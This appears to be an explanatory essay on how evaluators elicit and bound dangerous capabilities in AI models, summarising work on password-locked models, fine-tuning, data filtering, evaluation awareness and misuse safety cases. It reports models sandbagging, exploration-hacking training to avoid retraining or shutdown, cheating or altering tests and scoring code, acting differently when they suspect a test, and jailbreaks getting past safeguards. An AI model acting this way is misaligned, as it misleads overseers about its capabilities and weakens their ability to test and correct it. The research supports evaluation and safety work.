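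In a test of automated influence campaigns, the final version of Opus 5 refused to take part, which was good evidence about its safeguards but none about its ability. Anthropic therefore tested a helpful-only version, trained not to refuse, and found it well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets.

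Anthropic also looked for hidden failures in 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its description of the check, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts came from the final version, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and for any sign that the model had considered them. A random sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of anything that happens in 0.3% of transcripts. But the grader has to recognise it, and an earlier Claude model frequently missed implicit refusals when other researchers used it as a judge. Mowshowitz objects that the check relies on such intentions appearing in a model's written reasoning at least some of the time, which may not happen with more capable models.

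## What does fine-tuning recover, and when does it teach instead?

A helpful-only model attempts dangerous tasks, but it may do them worse than it could. An evaluator who suspects this can train the model on the task itself. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists this capability-specific fine-tuning as one of two common kinds of elicitation. The other, prompting a helpful-only model, is more convenient because a developer can evaluate many capabilities with the same model, without a separate training run for each dangerous task.

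Fine-tuning can succeed where prompting fails because a prompt only works if someone thinks of it. Language models learn from both good and bad writing, and small cues can determine which kind they produce. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) mentions earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator can't test every such cue. Fine-tuning avoids this search by adjusting the weights until the model gives good answers by default.

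In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies demonstrations (tasks paired with good answers), and training makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator only has to grade answers. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits tasks whose answers are easier to check than to produce, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally.

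### Abilities behind a password

To test how well these methods work, researchers need a model with a hidden ability of known size. Greenblatt and colleagues made several by training models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password. These are the password-locked models that METR suggested using to check its own procedure.

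For programming, maths problems and critiques of faulty code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. Final performance came close to the level reached with the password in programming and maths, but fell short of it in critiques. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because the letter of a right answer contains much less information than a page of code. Prompting, including worked examples and simple jailbreaks, recovered almost nothing unless the prompt contained something very close to the password.

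Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some models with a different password for each subject, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations from only one of those subjects. This usually restored performance in the other locked subjects too, although the effect varied between subjects on the multiple-choice test. Demonstrations from outside the locked subjects were much less effective.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found a similar pattern in a model with 70 billion weights. They trained some copies to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in all of these copies. Demonstrations of tasks on which the copies performed normally did not work, and neither did training them not to refuse. A helpful-only model can therefore still conceal an ability, and the evaluator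 may need at least one correct answer to the kind of question being tested, which for a weapons test means that someone has to know such an answer.

Evaluators don't always have good answers to train a model on. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a mediocre model, the locked models ended up better than that teacher but often far below their hidden level, and more demonstrations didn't bring them up to it. The locked models had partly learned to imitate the teacher's mistakes. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem will grow if models become better at a dangerous task than anyone who could demonstrate it.

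Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations, but only if the model has some early successes. In each of 50 rounds of one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, a grader picked the 64 best attempts, and the model trained on those. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques, as long as the model's visible performance wasn't too poor. It did much worse in maths when the locked model imitated a model that hardly ever solved the problems, and it failed when the locked model produced random text.

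Reinforcement learning needs correct answers to learn from. If a model succeeds at one attempt in 100, the first round produces about six correct answers. If it succeeds at one in a million, all 50 rounds together have a 3% chance of producing even one. A model that deliberately avoided success would cause the same problem. A sensible remedy is to train the model on mediocre demonstrations first, then use reinforcement learning. This combination often reached high performance in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

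The grades may also be unreliable or few. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines such cases with small Llama models. Reinforcement learning generalised well across all the settings only after the models had trained on more text from the relevant field and on written-out reasoning. A failed run may therefore mean that the model lacked the knowledge, or that it had the knowledge but started out poorly prepared to use it.

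Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities, because the lock is a simple rule and training on strong answers made them prominent in the model. Greenblatt and colleagues partly tested this with very small models. Those locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked later. The number of demonstrations was still small, but the result doesn't show how hard it would be to recover an ability that had never appeared in training as a finished skill.

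### Worst-case training of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that attackers could retrain as they liked. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

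They first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets. For some of these questions, it had to find mistakes that o3, another OpenAI model, had deliberately inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges in which it could run commands.

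On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the version trained on biology scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the missing refusals and the browser, so the gain came largely from lifting restrictions. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

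The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there was little restriction for training to remove. The trained version did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, every model scored 0% without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. None of the additional methods the team tried, including supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several proposed commands, added more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

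OpenAI compared these results with two baselines when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. The first was o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It never beat o3 in cybersecurity. The second baseline was the open-weight models that attackers could already download. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the trained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than one of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, with browsing. OpenAI concluded that a release would add little to existing biological risk, which contributed to its decision to release the model.

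The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same dangerous training. This errs on the side of caution. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in comparing each release with the last, which is that a series of open models could reach a dangerous level through small steps that each look unimportant.

### Does it matter where the ability came from?

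Suppose a model scores 20% on a dangerous task, and 70% after an evaluator trains it on 10,000 examples. The developer may object that the evaluator taught the model this ability. The strength of this objection depends on who else could do the same training.

Whether fine-tuning recovers an ability or teaches it matters very little for gpt-oss or a stolen copy of a closed model, because an attacker can train the model too. But if a company offers a model only through its own servers and doesn't allow fine-tuning, customers can't add an ability that takes 10,000 expert examples to teach. A hidden ability is a more immediate danger, because a new jailbreak could suddenly make it available.

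Since capability includes what a system can do after modification, a model with a hidden ability and a model that must be taught it both count as capable, and it is more useful to ask how much modification each needs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that someone with few resources may be able to elicit an existing ability, while teaching a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. They add that accuracy can't distinguish the two cases, because the two models can match each other's accuracy both before and after training.

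### How much did the model have to learn?

What differs is how much information the training has to supply. Donoway and colleagues measure it by asking how surprised the model is by each correct answer just before it trains on that answer. The surprise is −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Excess description length is the total surprise over the training examples, minus the surprise that would remain if the finished model answered the same number of new questions:

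excess description length = (sum of surprises before each update) − n × (average surprise of the finished model)

Two hypothetical models start by guessing at random among four options, so each correct answer carries 2 bits of surprise. Both train on 1,000 examples and finish with an average surprise of 0.2 bits. The first has a hidden ability and reaches its final level after ten examples, so it absorbs about 10 × (2 − 0.2) = 18 bits. The second has to learn the subject and improves steadily throughout. Its surprise averages 0.9 bits above the final level, so it absorbs about 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits, fifty times as much. A table of scores before and after training would show the same results for both models.

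*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether a model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how many parameters have to change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%, even though so few parameters can hold little new knowledge.

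Improvement after a small amount of training still doesn't prove that an ability was hidden. Early gains may come from learning the format, for example that the grader accepts only a single letter. One example can also teach a general rule. A model that can already decode simple ciphers when given the key could learn from one decoded message that the key is a shift of three letters, and then decode every later message.

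The speed of recovery is also hard to interpret. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) note that if an ability returns after, say, 200 training steps, it is unclear whether 200 is few enough to show that the model already had it. Some safeguards also deliberately slow fine-tuning, so slow recovery doesn't show that an ability was missing.

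### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger found a cleaner test for factual knowledge and applied it to unlearning, which is further training meant to delete knowledge from a finished model. For example, a developer might try to make a model forget the years of many historical events. The evaluator splits the events into two groups at random, retrains the model on the first group and tests it on the second. Learning the years in the first group doesn't reveal those in the second, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the retrained model gets the second group right far more often than chance allows, the information must have remained in its weights.

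They tried this on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods. Each time, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. Where unlearning had preserved the model's other abilities, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining. Guessing accounts for part of that figure, but most of the supposedly deleted knowledge was still there. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, 88% of its accuracy would be 53%, which keeps about four-fifths of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing.

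The test requires facts that are independent of each other, which limits its use. Deeb and Roger couldn't use a standard set of questions on dangerous knowledge as it stood, because some questions tested skills and others relied on the same information. Skills are harder to separate than dates because practice at breaking into one computer system can teach a model something about breaking into another. Success on the second system therefore doesn't prove that the model had the skill before it practiced on the first.

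### Models that never learned

Another approach is to compare the model with one that certainly lacks the ability. Researchers can produce such a model by filtering dangerous material out of its pretraining data. Unlike refusal training, filtering aims to prevent the model from learning the material at all. If it succeeds, a low test score would reflect a real lack of ability rather than missing evidence.

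O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, but their general knowledge didn't suffer.

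O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned these filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. For comparison, they did the same to unfiltered models that had undergone circuit-breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their dangerous knowledge, which the Wikipedia text can't have taught them, while the filtered models recovered none.

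If unrelated training brings an ability back, the ability was hidden. A failure to bring it back is much less informative, because in the password experiments, training on other subjects often failed to unlock abilities that the researchers knew were there.

A control model also helps evaluators distinguish recovery from ordinary improvement. Taylor and colleagues found that a single demonstration sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing, so a higher score alone does not show concealment.

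*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact example. The study, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns models that read sequences of amino acids instead of words. These models can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful in medicine but might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the data.

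They then fine-tuned the largest models on measurements from non-viral proteins only. For viral proteins, the correlation between the filtered model's predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank by only about a fifth, from about 0.12 to 0.091. Most of the filtered model's improvement therefore came from general practice at predicting mutations, rather than from recovering ability that filtering had hidden.

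### How long does removal last?

Filtering seems to work better in larger models. In the study of protein models, increasing the size from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins by 0.196, but a filtered model's by only 0.071. Both improved equally on other proteins. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same trend in language models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they removed individual words and word fragments, their largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

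Weaker filtering leaves more knowledge in the model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, relative to a baseline of random guessing. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. After training away the refusals, Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose data had not been cut in this way. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison could have missed a small effect, but halving those datasets evidently didn't remove the ability.

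Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training, if someone has the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins and fully restored average performance. For the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time and under 0.5% as much data as the original training. The cost rose with size, from roughly $1 for a model with 150 million weights to about $14 for one with 650 million. These models had not been trained on the viral proteins before, so cheap recovery can't by itself show that an ability was already present but hidden.

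The filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But Maiwald and colleagues calculate that a single such run would cost around $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap and expect the data to be the real obstacle. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for producing the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests from which they took their material, and truly dangerous data might be harder to assemble. Protein sequences are mostly public, so this obstacle hardly exists for protein models.

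A filter may also miss knowledge that a model picks up in other ways. Scale, an AI data company, studied Evo 2 with several research groups. Evo 2 is an open model of DNA whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Scale reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. But the study didn't compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier fine-tuning experiment on Evo 2, because without that comparison nobody can tell how much knowledge the filter removed.

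Filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad tendencies. Language models trained on text without toxic material are sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be rude or to go along with harmful requests from almost any text, because these tendencies don't require precise facts. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove.

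A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. A filtered model that fails a test without a search engine may therefore pass it with one. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model would offer limited help in such cases, because a person with the same search engine could find the passage directly.

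## What if the model resists the test or recognises it?

Evaluators can remove refusals because a refusal is a fixed behaviour. It is usually visible in the transcript, and a user who asks the same question as an evaluator gets much the same reply. Panfilov and colleagues found disguised refusals that aren't visible, but users get those too. If a model reacts to the test itself, however, its behaviour depends on whether anyone is observing it, so evaluators may learn little from a test about how it behaves the rest of the time.

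Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, lowers a capability score and produces wrong answers that look like ordinary mistakes. Quartz describes a model that reasoned through its options and then got six of ten questions wrong on purpose to appear less capable. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have put its ability at 40%.

An evaluator might check a low score by training the model with reinforcement learning and testing it again. Exploration hacking interferes with this check. If the model avoids successful actions during training, there is nothing to reinforce and the score stays low. The two low scores then seem to confirm each other.

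Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, allows a model to behave one way in tests and another in use, though it doesn't change a score by itself. Suppose a model takes harmful shortcuts in 2% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test tasks and 10% of real tasks, the evaluator will measure a rate of 3.8%, while the real rate is 18.2%.

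### Models built to resist training

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights, to underperform on certain tasks. They then tried to restore its performance with reinforcement learning that rewarded success. Reinforcement learning had unlocked most of the earlier password-locked models, which imitated a weaker model. Qwen3-14B instead followed a deliberate strategy of underperformance.

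One task, standing in for AI research, was to write fast code for graphics processors. A model that was only prompted to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, but a model trained to underperform stayed well below its normal level for more than 500 steps.

One biosecurity experiment used multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. It tested two versions of a model, each built to underperform in a different way. Reinforcement learning raised one from 25% to over 50% and left the other at chance. But *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, by Braun, Jang and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment of the same kind in which a model like the second stopped resisting after about 500 steps, when training used more attempts per question.

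Other versions underperformed only when the prompt contained a sign of a safety test. On programming problems, one passed about 65% of the checks without the sign and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the low score of a lightly trained version but barely changed the low score of a thoroughly trained one. In a biology test with a search tool, the model improved when the sign was absent and got worse when it was present, although the training rewarded correct answers in both cases.

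The type of grading also mattered. Models were less able to resist training on programming problems, where an attempt can earn partial credit by passing some of the checks, than on multiple-choice questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. An evaluator who expects resistance should therefore prefer tasks with partial credit.

### What gave them away

An evaluator who saw only the flat training curve couldn't distinguish these models from ones unable to learn the task. Jang and colleagues tried several checks that might tell them apart.

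The first was monitoring, in which another language model, GPT-5 mini, read each program and its short justification and rated how suspicious they looked. It also rated work from smaller Qwen models whose failures were genuine. It reliably told the two groups apart even when their task scores were similar, and did only slightly worse when its instructions were vague. Monitors that could read the model's written reasoning also worked well, because that reasoning explicitly described an intention to underperform.

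The second check added small random changes to the weights. As this noise increased, a model's normal performance fell steadily, while its suppressed performance rose at first and collapsed only when the noise became strong. Random noise is very unlikely to give a model programming skill, so a rise suggests that something was holding the score down. However, the researchers added the noise only to the adapter, a small set of extra weights that held the results of their own training. An evaluator who suspects an ordinary model of sandbagging wouldn't know which weights to add noise to.

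Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on the model's own attempts, worked quickly. In the biology test with the search tool, ten training steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98% when the test sign was present. The programming models took 80 to 100 steps to recover fully. They were trained on demonstrations from a model with only 4 billion weights, after the researchers had filtered out the poor demonstrations. A weaker teacher can evidently be enough when a computer can check the answers, but automatic checking is much harder to arrange for instructions on making a weapon.

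Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected, because they had narrowly trained the models to behave this way and the models wrote down what they were doing. A larger model that developed the same behaviour by itself might be harder to catch. The resistance might also have been weaker against other training methods, since the team tried only one reinforcement learning algorithm on one family of models.

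### How often do ordinary models reason this way?

Jang and colleagues also tested current commercial models that nobody had trained to resist. They told the models that they were in reinforcement learning and, in some versions, that a high score would lead to shutdown or retraining. Exploration hacking was rare when the models had the least information, but when they had the most, including a ready-made strategy for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the prompt supplied the strategy, these drops mainly show that the models can underperform on purpose, and are weak evidence of how likely they are to do so.

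The rates were higher when the models had to discover the same information in files. Twelve models each answered virology questions in 20 trials per condition, and another model judged their reasoning. It found exploration hacking in 23.3% of trials with the fullest information, 18.8% with less and 17.9% with the least. These differences could be due to chance, since the counts were 56, 45 and 43 out of 240 trials. Even the shortest files included a statement that the models were in training, so the 17.9% isn't an estimate for ordinary tests. Many models also reasoned about the training without underperforming. Braun and colleagues had earlier found such reasoning in about 10% of trials in a fictional military scenario, where the goal of the training conflicted with the models' own values.

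When models did underperform in the tests on dangerous biology, they more often did so to avoid revealing harmful information. They knowingly gave wrong answers and didn't mention the effect on their training. In a table of scores, this kind of sandbagging looks like a lack of knowledge, but it probably comes from the same safety training that produces refusals.

### What a model thinks the test is for

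According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses this evaluation awareness as a threat to the external validity of its fixed tests, meaning whether their results hold outside the test. It also describes other sources of evidence, including monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits that search for misbehaviour.

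The company's own research from a month earlier, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests were long tasks in which a model had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, although one might expect models to be on their best behaviour when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

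Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective or a false one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. One possible explanation is that a model continues despite a warning if it thinks the test is about finishing the task, but stops if it thinks the test is about caution.

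Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found a similar effect within a single model, Qwen3-32B. They gave it 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led the model to mention a test, and collected 500 replies to each. They then sorted the replies by what the model's reasoning said about the purpose of the request:

| Purpose mentioned in the reasoning | Replies | Refused |
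|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety limits | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test with no stated purpose | 1,103 | 77.2% |

Part of this difference arises because some requests led to one interpretation more often than others. When every request counts equally, the refusal rate is 49% for supposed tests of ability and 74% for supposed tests of limits, so the gap shrinks from 37 percentage points to 25. To check whether the interpretation itself affected the reply, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about being tested, and let the model continue. Ten of the eleven remarks shifted compliance in the expected direction. In the main comparison, compliance differed by 22 percentage points between a remark about abilities and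 one about limits.

According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Google DeepMind researchers report that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a test of skill.

Some models behave better when they notice a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

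*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, using a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, which described a benchmark that measures "agent behaviour", cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing a test changes nothing, but this line also gave away the test's objective. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

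### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Evaluators most often detect test awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Such remarks are becoming more common. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near American levels within a few months.

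Models can develop this ability without being trained for it directly, because a model that works out what a grader rewards will often score better. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that this kind of reasoning increased during reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities.

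Most cases of test awareness may also not appear in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. An evaluator who discarded every transcript that mentions a test would still keep most of the affected ones.

Developers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising tests, a technique called steering. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. The unsteered tests therefore made the models look somewhat better than they were, unless the steering itself caused part of the increase.

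Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B away from test awareness. Among replies that mentioned a test, the share that gave no purpose for it rose from 18.5% to 41.9%, while the share that said it was about safety limits fell only from 43.9% to 37.7%. A developer who reports only the overall drop in awareness hasn't shown that steering removed the kind that most affects the result.

### Why a safe test can give itself away

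Evaluators use invented companies, simulated search engines and networks without real users because a realistic test could hurt bystanders. Each of these can contain a detail that doesn't fit, such as a company with no past correspondence or a search engine that returns too few results. Chow reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it. Its average cheating rate across all of them was about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws. One task is weak evidence, but this result is what we would expect if the model had learned to recognise the traps rather than to stop cheating.

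Making tests more realistic solves only part of the problem, because a chance to do serious harm is itself a clue that the model is being tested. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a model's conversations is a test, and half of the tests offer an easy way to steal the model's weights, while only one real conversation in a million does. Out of a million conversations, about 50 tests and one real conversation would offer this opportunity. A model that knew these rates and saw the opportunity could be 98% sure it was in a test, even if every detail was perfectly realistic.

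OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* avoids invented scenes by starting from real conversations with the identifying details removed. The new model continues each conversation from a point where an older model replied. This should work well for common faults. But if an opportunity arises only once in a million conversations, an evaluator would need to replay about three million to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the new model uses tools, the evaluator also has to choose between real tools, which could delete someone's files, and simulated ones, which may again look wrong to the model.

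### Do capability tests escape the problem?

One reply is that this matters much less for tests of capability than for tests of propensity. A model that recognises a test can still show what it can do if it tries its best. If it writes a working exploit, it has that capability, whether or not it recognised the test. But good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

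A successful run is evidence of capability only if the success is genuine. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that evaluators have caught models changing the tests or the scoring code and looking up benchmark answers online. A model that tries hard to score well can therefore appear more capable than it is. Evaluators will catch many of these cases by reading the transcripts of successful runs.

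The reply fails when the model has a reason to score low, such as expecting a high score to lead to retraining or considering the question too dangerous to answer truthfully. Recognising a test may also make the model more likely to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri's model refused more often when it mentioned being tested, even if the test was of its abilities, although differences between the requests may explain some of that. A helpful-only model would avoid most of those refusals, but it could still sandbag. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 sandbagged more than the ordinary version.

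An evaluator therefore needs some evidence that the model was trying. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so a model that deliberately failed during training could in principle have looked safer than it was. In cybersecurity, though, OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning, which quickly restored performance in Jang and colleagues' models. It added little to gpt-oss's performance, so deliberate underperformance is an unlikely explanation for the model's low cybersecurity scores.

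## What can be concluded from a test that finds nothing?

The public can use only the model that a developer releases, with its safeguards on. One could therefore argue that evaluators should test that version and don't need to know what the model could do without safeguards. A safety case needs only one sound argument. If the safeguards reliably stop harmful use, it makes no difference whether the model could give instructions for making a nerve agent without them. On this view, the only evidence evaluators lose because of restrictions is about a system that nobody will use.

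*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out such an argument for an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get answers to them despite the safeguards. The developer records how long this takes and estimates how many novices would give up.

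Suppose a novice needs 300 answers and could get ten a day without safeguards, finishing in 30 days. If getting around the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. If 40 of every 100 novices would persist for 30 days but only 5 would persist for 90, the safeguards cut the number who get all 300 answers by a factor of eight.

But how likely those five are to succeed depends on how good the answers are, so the developer still has to measure the unrestricted model to do the calculation. The developer also needs that model to grade the red team's results, because they are scored on a scale where 1 means as helpful as an answer without safeguards. A developer with only the restricted version could assume the worst, for example that anyone who gets all 300 answers succeeds, but then the safeguards would have to stop almost everyone.

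The conclusion also depends on how hard the red team tried. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving the red team advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser filter settings. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues want the attacks to continue after release, with a month to fix any serious weakness. In their example simulation, a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because misuse takes time. They concede that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

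Some safeguards have held up well under attack. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as methods that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each for under $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI doesn't treat this result as certifying that the models are safe. The novices in the example safety case have up to $30,000, so some of them could afford to search beyond $14,000.

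The UK AI Security Institute had earlier found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

### When the safeguards no longer apply

Clymer and colleagues compare safeguards to a jail that keeps a robber away from a diamond, which is safe only as long as the jail holds.

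Safeguards stop working if someone publishes or steals the weights, and they may stop working if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' practices in early 2025, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made it trivial to remove the refusals. A new jailbreak has much the same effect without changing the weights. In each case, the harm depends on what the unrestricted model can do, which tests of the restricted version may not have measured.

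If the concern is that a model will try to get around its safeguards, its capability matters even while the safeguards hold. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that a red team's attacks must then be at least as good as any the model could devise. This becomes hard to justify once the model's abilities are comparable to human experts'. An argument that safeguards will contain a model therefore also needs an upper bound on the model's capability.

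### Why a failure gives only a lower bound

If a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, it can solve at least 30%, and a better evaluator may get it to solve more. If it solves none, the test shows only that it can solve at least 0%, which is true of every model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that current methods can't provide an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out a model's best performance. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% before Project Naptime gave no sign of how much higher it could score.

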